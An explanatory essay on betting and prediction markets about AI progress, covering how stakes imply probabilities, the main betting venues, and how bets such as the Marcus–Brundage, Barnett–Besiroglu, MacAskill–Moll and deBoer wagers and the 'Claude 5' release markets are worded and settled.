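# Prediction-market bets on AI progress and the problems of settling them

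## How a bet on AI progress works

A bet on AI progress is a wager, a traded contract or a scored forecast whose outcome depends on what AI can do, or has done to the world, by a stated date. People who disagree about how fast AI is advancing use these bets to replace an open-ended argument with a claim that will turn out true or false. Some bet privately against a named opponent. Others use a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out depending on whether a stated event happens, or a site that collects and scores probability forecasts without taking money. In every case, someone must eventually declare the answer Yes or No, or void the question as unanswerable. Forecasters call this decision the resolution, and it determines all payouts and scores.

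One such argument is over whether AI will cause explosive economic growth within a few years or growth will continue much as before. In August 2026, five people, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll, made a private bet on whether US output per person will jump by the end of 2033. MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, and Moll and one other person bet $240,000 that it won't, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the written summary of their agreement.

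The same disagreement could take two other forms. An exchange could list a contract that pays $1 if the leap comes and nothing if it doesn't, and let thousands of strangers trade it. Or a forecasting site could ask anyone to enter a probability and score the answers in 2034. Participants would risk different things in each form, and an observer would have to infer a probability from their behaviour differently.

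### From stakes to a probability

The forecasting site is the easy case, since the forecaster simply types the number. With a private bet the observer has to work it out from the stakes. Let p be the probability of the leap. MacAskill's side gains $240,000 with probability p and loses $60,000 with probability 1 − p, so on average it breaks even when

p × 240,000 = (1 − p) × 60,000.

Solving for p gives 60,000 ÷ 300,000, or 20%. That break-even figure is the implied probability, and the general rule is short:

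implied probability = stake on the event ÷ total pot.

Odds express the same ratio. At 4:1, each dollar bet on the event is matched by four dollars bet against it, so the implied probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), again 20%. People write odds in either order (the summary of the growth bet has both "4:1" and "1:4"), so it is safer to check how much each side pays the other if it loses.

Neither side of the growth bet has to believe that the probability is 20%. Someone who puts it at 30% and stakes the full $60,000 on the leap expects to gain 0.3 × $240,000 − 0.7 × $60,000 = $30,000. Someone who puts it at 5% and takes the other side expects to gain 0.95 × $60,000 − 0.05 × $240,000 = $45,000. The bet can happen because both expect to profit. If the bettors care only about the money, an outsider can infer that one side's probability is above 20% and the other's is below it, but not what either probability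 is.

A contract works the same way. Someone who buys at 20 cents risks 20 cents to gain 80, which is again odds of 4:1. The buyer breaks even on average if the event has a 20% chance, so traders read a 20-cent price as a 20% probability. A buyer of 300,000 such contracts would pay $60,000 and collect $300,000 if the leap came, the same position as MacAskill's side. The traders on the other side would put up the remaining 80 cents per contract, or $240,000.

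*Could Gambling Save Science* (Robin Hanson, 1990) explains how such contracts are created. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one marked "$10 if rain" and the other "$10 if not rain". The bank takes no risk, because exactly one coupon will pay. The holder can then sell either coupon, and if the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the market estimate of the chance of rain is 32%. The other coupon should sell for about $6.80, since at any lower price a trader could buy both for less than $10 and keep the difference.

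One advantage of a market price over the terms of a private bet is that strangers can correct it. Anyone who thinks 20 cents is too low has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) cites the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, for the view that a price in a liquid market (one with enough trading that a single order barely moves it) is "generally regarded" as the market's assessment of the odds. Many AI questions interest only a small crowd, so their markets may not be liquid. Traders can also sell before the question is settled, whereas the growth bettors have to wait to see how the economy grows.

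Contracts on AI are often narrower than the arguments that prompt them. The Information, a technology news site, reported that traders on the two biggest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing within the next calendar year that it had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system as smart as a person. On Manifold, a play-money site, traders were evenly split on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. These figures can't conflict, because the first is about what OpenAI will announce and the second is about when AGI will exist.

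### Where people place the bets

Manifold is the most permissive of the well-known venues. According to its FAQ, anyone can write a question on any subject. The question's author usually decides the answer too. Traders use mana, a play currency. The company experimented with cash prizes but ended that programme in February 2025, according to Ahmed's *Manifold Predictions Review*. In November 2026, Manifold's page *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* still offered newcomers 1,000 mana to start trading. It also linked to a separate exchange, MNX, where people could trade the same contract with real money.

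Metaculus is a forecasting site rather than a market, and its forecasters risk their reputation for accuracy instead of money. They enter probabilities, and the site scores these against what happens and publishes the combined forecast along with its past performance, according to Sports Illustrated's *Beyond Kalshi and Polymarket*. Users can propose questions, but staff review them before they open.

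People have long disagreed about whether prediction markets need real money to make participants careful. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) argues that they don't, citing an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago. He isn't neutral, since he has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, but people who insist on real money often run or use real-money exchanges.

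Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money, in USDC (a cryptocurrency token pegged to the dollar) on Polymarket and in ordinary dollars on Kalshi. According to Odds Reference, a review site, both companies choose which markets to list, whereas Manifold lets users open them freely. Kalshi may be loosening this control a little. In *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights*, Gouker (2026) reports finding new documentation for markets that users could request, though only on subjects such as the weather at a given place or the cancellation of a concert.

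The two also differ in their legal position, which is still changing. Kalshi is an American exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket long operated offshore, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* described it in January 2026 as on its way into the United States. By November it had both American and overseas platforms, according to IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms*. A few weeks earlier, Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, relayed a report that the CFTC was again investigating US users' access to the site. Several state attorneys general have sued both companies for running unlicensed gambling. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* reports the companies' response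 that their contracts are financial derivatives and that only the CFTC may regulate them.

AI is a small part of this business. Kalshi handled roughly $142 billion of trades in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker's figures, and the Congressional Research Service attributes more than 85% of its volume to sports. By comparison, bets on a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million when The Information reported on them.

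### Why bet on an argument at all

The idea that people who disagree should bet is much older than these companies. Hanson quotes a challenge from about 1651, in which physicians shut out by the British medical schools proposed a bet of 300 florins. The two sides would divide several hundred poor patients by lot between their rival methods of treatment and count the funerals.

Hanson himself complained that universities reward researchers for being popular rather than right. He proposed "idea futures", markets on scientific claims. His best example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. With such a market, Hanson argued, Wegener could have offered a small bet at 1-4 odds to show that he gave himself at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents would then have had to let that estimate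 stand or bet enough money to lower it, since ridicule alone wouldn't have moved the price. Hanson claimed that the market would produce a visible consensus and give everyone who contributed to it an incentive to be careful and honest.

He knew that someone would have to word the claims and someone else would have to judge them, and he devoted most of the paper to objections. One was that betting suits only clear-cut matters like horse races. He replied that every way of rewarding researchers needs some arbiter of quality, and that most scientific controversies eventually settle well enough to pay off a bet. That is a fair reply about science over a century, but it is less reassuring for a bet that falls due in December. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) describes how economists in Stockholm later tried a version of the idea, using a market on which psychology papers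 would fail to replicate.

The most famous bet of this kind was a private one. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who held that raw materials would not grow dearer in the long run, challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted disaster from population growth. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose five metals and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference; if it fell, Ehrlich's group would. It fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. (Since the payment depended on how far prices moved, this bet had no fixed odds and the formula above gives no implied probability for it.)

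Ehrlich's side wrote that bets are "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this line in Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* and replies that bets are at least a great way to make people tone down their rhetoric.

The slogan for this view comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). The forecaster Nate Silver had offered to bet the television host Joe Scarborough that Barack Obama would win re-election, with the proceeds going to charity. The New York Times, which published Silver's blog, thought this unseemly, but Tabarrok thought the newspaper should demand such bets. He argued that a bet costs a bluffer more than someone sincere, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

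To avoid giving the forecaster a stake in the result, he also proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, pick the side at random, and tell Silver which side only after the election. This removes the stake in who wins, but it also removes the average penalty for a bad forecast. Suppose the model says 80% and the truth is 60%. A Yes contract then costs 80 cents and is worth 60, while a No contract costs 20 cents and is worth 40, so choosing between them at random loses nothing on average. The bet penalizes bad forecasts only if a critic may choose the side.

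In a later post, Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that the tax also reduces the supply of bullshit, because people who may have to bet think more carefully first. His co-blogger Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan partly agreed in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, but argued that the duty taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

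Now that prediction markets exist at scale, some of their early supporters sound disappointed. Astral Codex Ten finds that the prices are good but that the markets haven't revolutionized society. *Prediction Markets Need Prestige Signals to Fulfill Their Mission* credits them with making wild claims by pundits rarer, since anyone can now ask a pundit why he doesn't bet, but no longer expects them to transform the search for truth. These are impressions rather than measurements, though they come from people who had hoped for more.

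### Three places where a bet can fail

The first is the question, which turns a broad claim into a specific, checkable condition with a date. Forecasters call this operationalization, and the resulting condition may not capture what people were arguing about. When Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends such as carbon dioxide levels and cropland per person, he refused. He had been arguing about human welfare, and said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and they wanted to bet on the condition of the track.

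A bet must also be settled. Simon and Ehrlich could settle theirs easily because it was on metal prices, which are published. No published figure shows whether AGI has arrived, or whether a company's new model is the one the question meant, so two sides can watch the same event and each claim to have won.

The third is the inference people draw after a bet is settled. Many took Simon's win as proof that ingenuity overcomes scarcity. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) checked the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such ten-year bets, and by a wide margin. Simon was right about the 1980s, the only period his bet covered.

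## Turning a disagreement into a question that can be settled

Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about whether a growing population would make people poorer, and they bet on the price of five metals. People who bet on AI similarly have to turn their disagreement into a question about something measurable, because nobody can look up whether AI is "advancing explosively" or "mostly hype".

Both sides must be able to check the condition they choose, so that they later agree on whether it was met. They must also assign it different probabilities beforehand. If both give it a 20% chance, they have no bet to make, even if they disagree about everything else.

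It is hard to find a question that optimists and sceptics disagree about and that a measurement can settle. They disagree most sharply about large, vague things such as general intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. They would often make much the same forecast about things that can be measured, such as exam scores. Four bets that people have made or offered since 2022 handle this problem in different ways.

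### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set out a bet on ten tasks. Marcus was a well-known sceptic of generative AI, while Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was bullish on AI progress. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks come from Marcus's earlier proposals for bets about AGI. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

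An ordinary adult could do four of the tasks. An AI system must follow a film it has not seen before, know when to laugh and answer questions about the characters. It must do much the same for a novel, write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Two more tasks call for a professional: writing a persuasive legal brief that cites no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The remaining four, which would challenge even the world's best experts, are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

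The proofs are the easiest to judge because a proof-checking program either accepts or rejects a formal proof, though someone still has to confirm that it proves what the original paper claimed. Anyone can look up whether a legal case exists. Testers can look for bugs, but finding none doesn't prove there are none. Taste partly determines whether a biography is "engaging" and almost entirely determines whether a book or screenplay deserves a prize. Scientists would have to judge the discovery, and they often take years to agree on which discoveries mattered.

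Brundage needs successes on eight of the ten tasks, so he can't win unless the judges accept at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. A reader who was optimistic about AI commented that few people can do any of these three and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it by the deadline at modest cost, even if nobody has built the system, so Brundage won't lose a task merely because it was unprofitable. The terms suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task as a guide to "modest". The judges may also rule on how general the successful systems are, since ten separate systems wouldn't satisfy the bettors.

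These terms keep the bet focused on what the two men disagree about, which is what AI can do. Both accepted in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But the judges may have to estimate what a system would have achieved if someone had tried, and two honest panels could easily reach different conclusions.

The bettors have already had to soften the mathematics task, which originally required an AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. They did so after Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about this requirement with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. The AI must now succeed on all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. The papers' proofs may use only theorems and definitions that are in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that a reader could trace back to those libraries within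 a limited number of extra pages.

The new version is easier and much clearer, though the bettors left the page limit "TBA" and let the judges make the final decision. A perfect score is also a harsh standard, because a system that converted 95% of such papers correctly would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The bet was still open in late June 2026. The judges may take months after the deadline to decide, so it might not be settled until well into 2028.

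### Seven published milestones

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to leave much less to judgement. In April 2022 they responded to a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The post's writer saw a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They would win if no more than one of seven milestones occurred by the deadline. Takers could have even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 odds in the pair's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

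| Milestone | Threshold | Barnett's view in retrospect |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | Above 80% in every subject | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| Size of a single training run | More than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing was doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would be enough |
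| MATH, school competition problems | Above 90% without a calculator or code | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| APPS, programming problems | Above 80% on the competition-level problems with a single attempt at each | The tests were poor, and incorrect programs could pass them |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal | The difficulty had perhaps been overstated |
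| Dishwashing robot | Handles the dishes with an error rate below 1%, in less than 120% of a person's time | Still probably right to doubt it |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett and Besiroglu defined their terms in great detail. For each benchmark, they required a public document with the score and excluded results from models that had seen test questions in training. They accepted a robot video only if it reported the failure rate, and they used a time study from a blog post to establish how long people take to do the dishes. If anyone disputed the robot's performance, they would email the paper or video's first author. They would price the training run at the lowest rate among Google, Microsoft and Amazon, adjusted for inflation.

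Rules like these leave an arbiter little to decide, but they make the outcome depend on what people choose to publish. A laboratory could have a model that clears every threshold and report nothing. On the page of Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained why he expected to lose and said that one of the few things that could still prevent it was people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. Marcus and Brundage's judges could reach a decision even if such results were missing.

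By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose. He reviewed the milestones one at a time and was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about nearly all of them. He explained on Manifold that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't noticed he would lose if past trends merely continued.

His clearest mistake was about MATH. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as a set of hard competition problems, and the best score at the time, 6.9%, seemed to confirm this. When he downloaded the problems, he found that many were routine and some were simple enough for the calculation website Wolfram Alpha to solve. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already outdated. A clear threshold can still fail to measure what the person who chose it thinks it measures. One reader disputed his harsh verdict on the other milestones, pointing out that ordinary people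 score only about 35% on MMLU and experts about 90%, so 80% was not a low bar.

Critics on the forum made a different complaint, that the bet didn't contradict the post it answered. In the 2030 version, Barnett's side put up $500 against $1,500, so the implied probability of two or more milestones was 1,500 ÷ 2,000, or 75%. Suppose a reader agreed with the post that dangerous AI had a 30% chance of arriving in that period, and gave the easier milestones a 60% chance. That reader should refuse the bet, and the refusal wouldn't be evidence against the post.

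Barnett thought it more likely than not that he would lose the 2030 version of the bet, but the odds compensated him for that. If he put his chance of losing at 60%, for instance, he could expect to gain 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300. Both parties could therefore expect the milestones to be met and still make the bet.

The pair said in their defence that they had also offered even odds for 2026, and that AGI could hardly be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. The original post's writer disagreed, arguing that a system might become dangerous through extraordinary skill at software engineering, even if it understood the physical world not much better than existing models did. Barnett saw a huge gap between success on benchmarks and a transformed economy. He had chosen benchmarks because he thought people with quite different theories of how AI would develop could all accept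 them. He told critics who wanted other terms to suggest some, since "coming up with good concrete bets about AI timelines is actually really damn hard".

Two people took the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had strictly lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for example, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He expected that any win would be on a technicality, which didn't interest him. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both men paid.

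Their concessions settled the debts but left open which milestones would occur. The Manifold market depended on the milestones themselves, and in February 2025 its traders still gave the pair an 8% chance. About three years after the offer, one forum member observed that all the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met, but the robot and self-driving car milestones had not.

### Output per person

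Bettors can avoid Barnett's gap between benchmarks and the economy by betting on the economy directly. MacAskill, Moll and the other parties to the August 2026 growth bet did this with a figure from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is 15% or more above the highest figure recorded for any quarter at least a year earlier.

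The comparison with the peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and returns to 100 a year later, it has grown by 17.6% in that year. This growth doesn't count, because output per person is no higher than before the slump.

The parties agreed on the terms in two days on X, and added this rule on the second day. Another late addition was that only humans count as people. If official statisticians ever included AI systems in the population, output per person could stagnate even while total output exploded.

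The bettors also planned for revisions to GDP. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Once they have settled, later revisions won't reopen the bet. If the BEA abandons the series or the result is otherwise ambiguous, a neutral arbiter, whom they have yet to choose, will decide the outcome.

The condition is very clear, and it is close to what these people disagree about, which is growth. But it doesn't directly measure what AI can do. The terms don't require AI to have caused the growth, and very capable AI might not produce it in time. Barnett, explaining why he still expected a long wait for AI to transform human life, said that regulation or war might delay this for years even if the software was impressive. If Moll's side wins, the losers can still say that AI was capable enough but the country wasn't ready to use it.

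A single cut-off also discards a lot of information. If output per person grew by 10% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would nearly double (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), which would be astonishing for a rich country. Moll's side would still win the bet, because growth had not reached 15% in any single year.

### Seventeen conditions at once

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer and AI sceptic, offered to bet Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy within three years. He based the bet on many economic figures instead of one. He argued that economic indicators are "more-or-less objective and measurable", whereas debates about AGI or "the Singularity" let people "move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*).

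Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces deBoer's seventeen conditions. He wins only if all of them are true on 14 February 2029.

| Subject | What must be true for deBoer to win |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force; no occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; labour productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
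| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year |
| Companies | The median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by no more than 45%; real median pay in computing and mathematics has fallen by no more than 60%; graduates still earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education |
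| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean |

Most of these limits are extremely wide. In a comment under Kling's post, evidently his own, deBoer said that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it difficult to set thresholds that another such catastrophe wouldn't cross. But with limits this wide, he could win even with unemployment at 17% and share prices down by half, in an economy nobody would call normal. Several Manifold users made this objection, and one refused to bet because neither result would mean anything.

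Wide limits make each condition likely to hold, but there are many conditions. If n independent conditions each hold with probability p, they all hold with probability pⁿ. At 98% each, twelve conditions all hold 78% of the time, and seventeen 71%. So deBoer could be 98% sure of every line in the table and still have a 29% chance of losing.

The conditions are correlated. A depression, for example, would both raise unemployment and lower share prices. This overlap helps him. If all seventeen conditions always failed together, they would all hold 98% of the time. If no two ever failed together, their probabilities of failure would add up to 17 × 2% = 34%, and he would win 66% of the time. Individual probabilities of 98% are therefore compatible with any joint probability from 66% to 98%.

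Manifold traders were far less sure than 98% about the individual conditions. On a separate Manifold page that priced each one, they gave 71% to the condition on occupational categories, 78% to the one on productivity, and mostly between 85% and 92% to the rest. If the conditions were independent and the other fifteen averaged 90%, deBoer would have only a 0.71 × 0.78 × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 11% chance of winning. Traders on the combined question gave him 61%. Careless pricing on a play-money site may explain some of the gap, but the 61% makes sense only if traders expect the conditions to fail together.

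The 71% is also a ceiling on the chance that all seventeen conditions hold, since they can't all hold more often than any one of them does. Much of the risk therefore comes from the single condition about occupations, and deBoer didn't define its key term, "category". The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into a few broad groups and hundreds of narrow ones. Kling thought the condition was rash because some tiny sub-category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. On Manifold, one trader assumed that "category" meant the broad groups. Another replied that it means the narrow ones in the bureau's manual, and pointed to interpreters and translators as already vulnerable. On the narrow reading, deBoer could lose a bet about the whole economy because of a fall in translation jobs alone.

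He left smaller gaps too. He named no source for the Gini coefficient or for the shares of income and wealth, and economists' estimates of these differ. He also did not specify which release of the figures would count, although nobody will have complete data for 14 February 2029 that day.

Bettors who list many conditions can require only some of them to be met. Marcus and Brundage require eight successes out of ten. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and a different Marcus require two out of three revenue figures to fall below set levels. They say that many definitions of a crash face confounding factors.

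Bets that depend on only part of a list can also mislead. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose theirs if more than one of seven milestones occurred. If the milestones had been independent, with a 25% chance each, two or more would have occurred about 56% of the time. The pair could have thought every milestone unlikely and still been more likely to lose than win at even odds. General progress in AI tends to raise many scores at once, so the true figure would have differed, but anyone who sets such terms needs to estimate the odds for the whole list as well as for each item.

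Alexander didn't accept deBoer's date. He said that his median for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few years more, but that he would make the same bet for 2036, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026). A few months later, in *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2034, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The terms of the bet were mostly checkable, but the date was too early for the two men to expect different answers, because someone with Alexander's views can easily think, as deBoer does, that the economy will probably look normal in early 2029. Kling, who rejects deBoer's scepticism, gave him about a 60% chance of winning over three years and expected many or all of deBoer's limits to fall within six or eight.

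### Clarity, closeness and speed

The growth bet is the clearest of the four because it relies on one published number and has a rule for close calls. Barnett and Besiroglu's terms are nearly as strict. Most of deBoer's terms are clear, but the outcome of his bet could depend on one undefined word. Marcus and Brundage's bet depends heavily on judges they have not yet chosen.

The ranking changes when the bets are judged by how closely they match the underlying dispute. Marcus and Brundage do well because they agreed beforehand on what eight successes would mean. The growth bettors also do well, provided the dispute is about growth rather than what AI can do. DeBoer does less well because his limits allow a great deal of change that he would presumably have to call disruption. Barnett and Besiroglu do worst because people on both sides could expect the same milestones and draw different conclusions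 from them.

Benchmarks are still worth using, because questions about them divide people with short and long AI timelines to some extent, though less neatly than the two camps' arguments might suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher scores, for example on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI didn't assume this would be the case, because someone can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Barnett, for example, holds that combination of views.

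In March 2025, Litt, the mathematician who objected to Marcus and Brundage's proof task, bet Besiroglu at 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Besiroglu, who had bet against rapid progress in 2022, was now betting on it. The bet addresses Litt's dispute about as directly as a question on mathematical research can, but Litt himself will judge the papers, so Besiroglu has to trust his opponent to rule fairly. That trust looks well placed so far, as Litt now expects to lose, according to a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). The arrangement works between two people who respect each other, but it would be a strange basis for a market among thousands of strangers.

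A close question usually takes years to answer. Moll's side can't win before early 2034, when the BEA publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, although MacAskill's side could win as soon as a qualifying quarter appears. Alexander preferred a date of 2036 for deBoer's wager. To keep people interested over such periods, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace the single long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

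Longer bets also leave more time for outside events to affect the result. One person who wanted the 2030 version of their bet asked for it to be void if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down, because a slowdown would change the outcome without showing who had been right about the technology. Someone who wants an answer within months usually has to bet on a smaller question, such as which company will top a leaderboard in June or whether a particular model will be released by Christmas.

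## When no model carries the name in the question

People write questions about release dates months before a launch, often before the company has settled on a name, so they guess the name from the last model's number. After Claude 4, for example, they expect Claude 5. A named version is a model that a question identifies by its expected product name. The company doesn't have to use the name that bettors guessed, so these questions can be hard to settle even though anyone can check the company's website to see whether a model is there.

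A question about "Claude 5" could cover only a product that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells under that name, or it could cover Anthropic's next flagship model, whatever the company calls it.

Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026) depends almost entirely on the model's name. It required Anthropic to release a model named "Claude Fable", with or without a number, and resolved Yes on 9 June 2026, the day such a model came out. Manifold's *Will Anthropic release Claude 5 Opus (or equivalent next-gen flagship)* (2026) depends on the model's role instead, and counts any next-generation flagship after Claude Opus 4.6, "by whatever name".

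A label is easy to check, but a marketing department can change the answer without any change in the technology. A role is closer to what people dispute about the pace of AI, but someone must decide which model fills it. An automated trader commented on the flagship question that "next-generation" was vague and that a 4.7 or 4.8 might come first. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, according to Value The Markets' *Impact of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release on Market Predictions*. It was the next flagship, but it was unclear whether it was also next-generation because the question didn't define a generation.

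### How "Claude 5" became Claude Fable 5

Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?* was a set of contracts with the same rules but different deadlines, ranging from the end of 2025 to 30 September 2026. Trading in them had passed $3.6 million by mid-May. A product would count if it was either "explicitly named Claude 5" or "recognized as a successor to Claude 4" in the way that Claude 3 had followed Claude 2. Claude 4.5 "or similar" would not count. A successor clause is wording that lets a model with a different name count in this way.

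The clause doesn't specify who has to recognize the successor. The main resolution source was official information from Anthropic, with news reports as a check, but a company can launch a model without calling it a successor.

For weeks, traders thought Claude 5 was unlikely to launch by 30 June. The June contract was priced at 18 cents on 13 May, and Accrue's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?* lists it at 16 cents on 4 June.

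Five days later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. No product was called "Claude 5", but within hours of the launch traders were paying between 88 and 99.9 cents for Yes on a similar contract with a 12 June deadline, according to Polymarket Explorer, which lists the exchange's trades. By 10 June the same site showed the 30 June contract at 100%, about six times what a buyer would have paid for Yes on 4 June.

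These prices show that traders expected Polymarket to accept Fable 5 as Claude 5, but they don't show whether it did or whether anyone disputed the outcome.

The traders had good reasons. The new model was numbered 5, and Anthropic said its capabilities exceeded those of any model it had made generally available. When access returned in July after an interruption, the company advertised "5th-generation intelligence" in an announcement listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That is close to an official statement that a new generation had arrived, though it came three weeks after the launch.

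One argument against counting Fable as Claude 5 was that Anthropic had sold its earlier generations in three sizes, named Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Fable was none of them. When news of a model called Mythos leaked in March, an automated trader on Manifold's *Anthropic's Claude 5 released before 4/20* argued that Mythos was a new tier above Opus and therefore "is NOT Claude 5", and took the leak as a reason to bet more on No.

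The rules of that Manifold market were less coherent than Polymarket's. One sentence required the model to be "explicitly branded" as Claude 5. Another accepted minor variations and "other names for a model generally expected to be called Claude 5". Fable 5 would have failed the first test but might have passed the second. It came out after the market's April deadline, so nobody had to decide which test applied.

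Manifold's *Claude 5 (Anthropic) release date*, a larger market with 323 traders, dropped the sentence about branding and kept the one about expectations. On 9 May its traders gave a 23% chance of a release before July, close to Polymarket's 18% four days later. But the two markets could settle differently, because Polymarket's successor clause depends on the model's place in the line once it is out, while Manifold's depends on what people expected the company to call the model beforehand. A leak can therefore stop Manifold's clause from applying, since traders who know that the coming model is Mythos or Fable no longer generally expect it to be called Claude 5.

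Kalshi chose a third wording, "A model called Claude 5 or greater", which Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?* reproduces. The words "or greater" cover the case where Anthropic skips a number and releases Claude 6, but they don't help if it puts a new word in the middle of the name.

### Shared numbers and half-steps

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5 and later released Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. A question about when "Claude 5" would arrive can be settled by whichever came first. If the question is how well "Claude 5" will do on a test, its author has to say which of the three models to test.

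Some question writers avoided the problem by naming the tier. Manifold's *Will Anthropic release Claude Opus 5 by August 31, 2026?* (2026) counts only a model marketed as "Opus 5" or "Claude 5 Opus", so Fable 5 couldn't settle it however capable it was. Polymarket later asked about the next Claude Opus model. According to Orrery's *Will the next Claude Opus model be released on July 25, 2026?*, Opus 4.9 or Opus 5 would qualify, but a Fable or Mythos would not. Because this label has no number, it works even when nobody can guess the next one.

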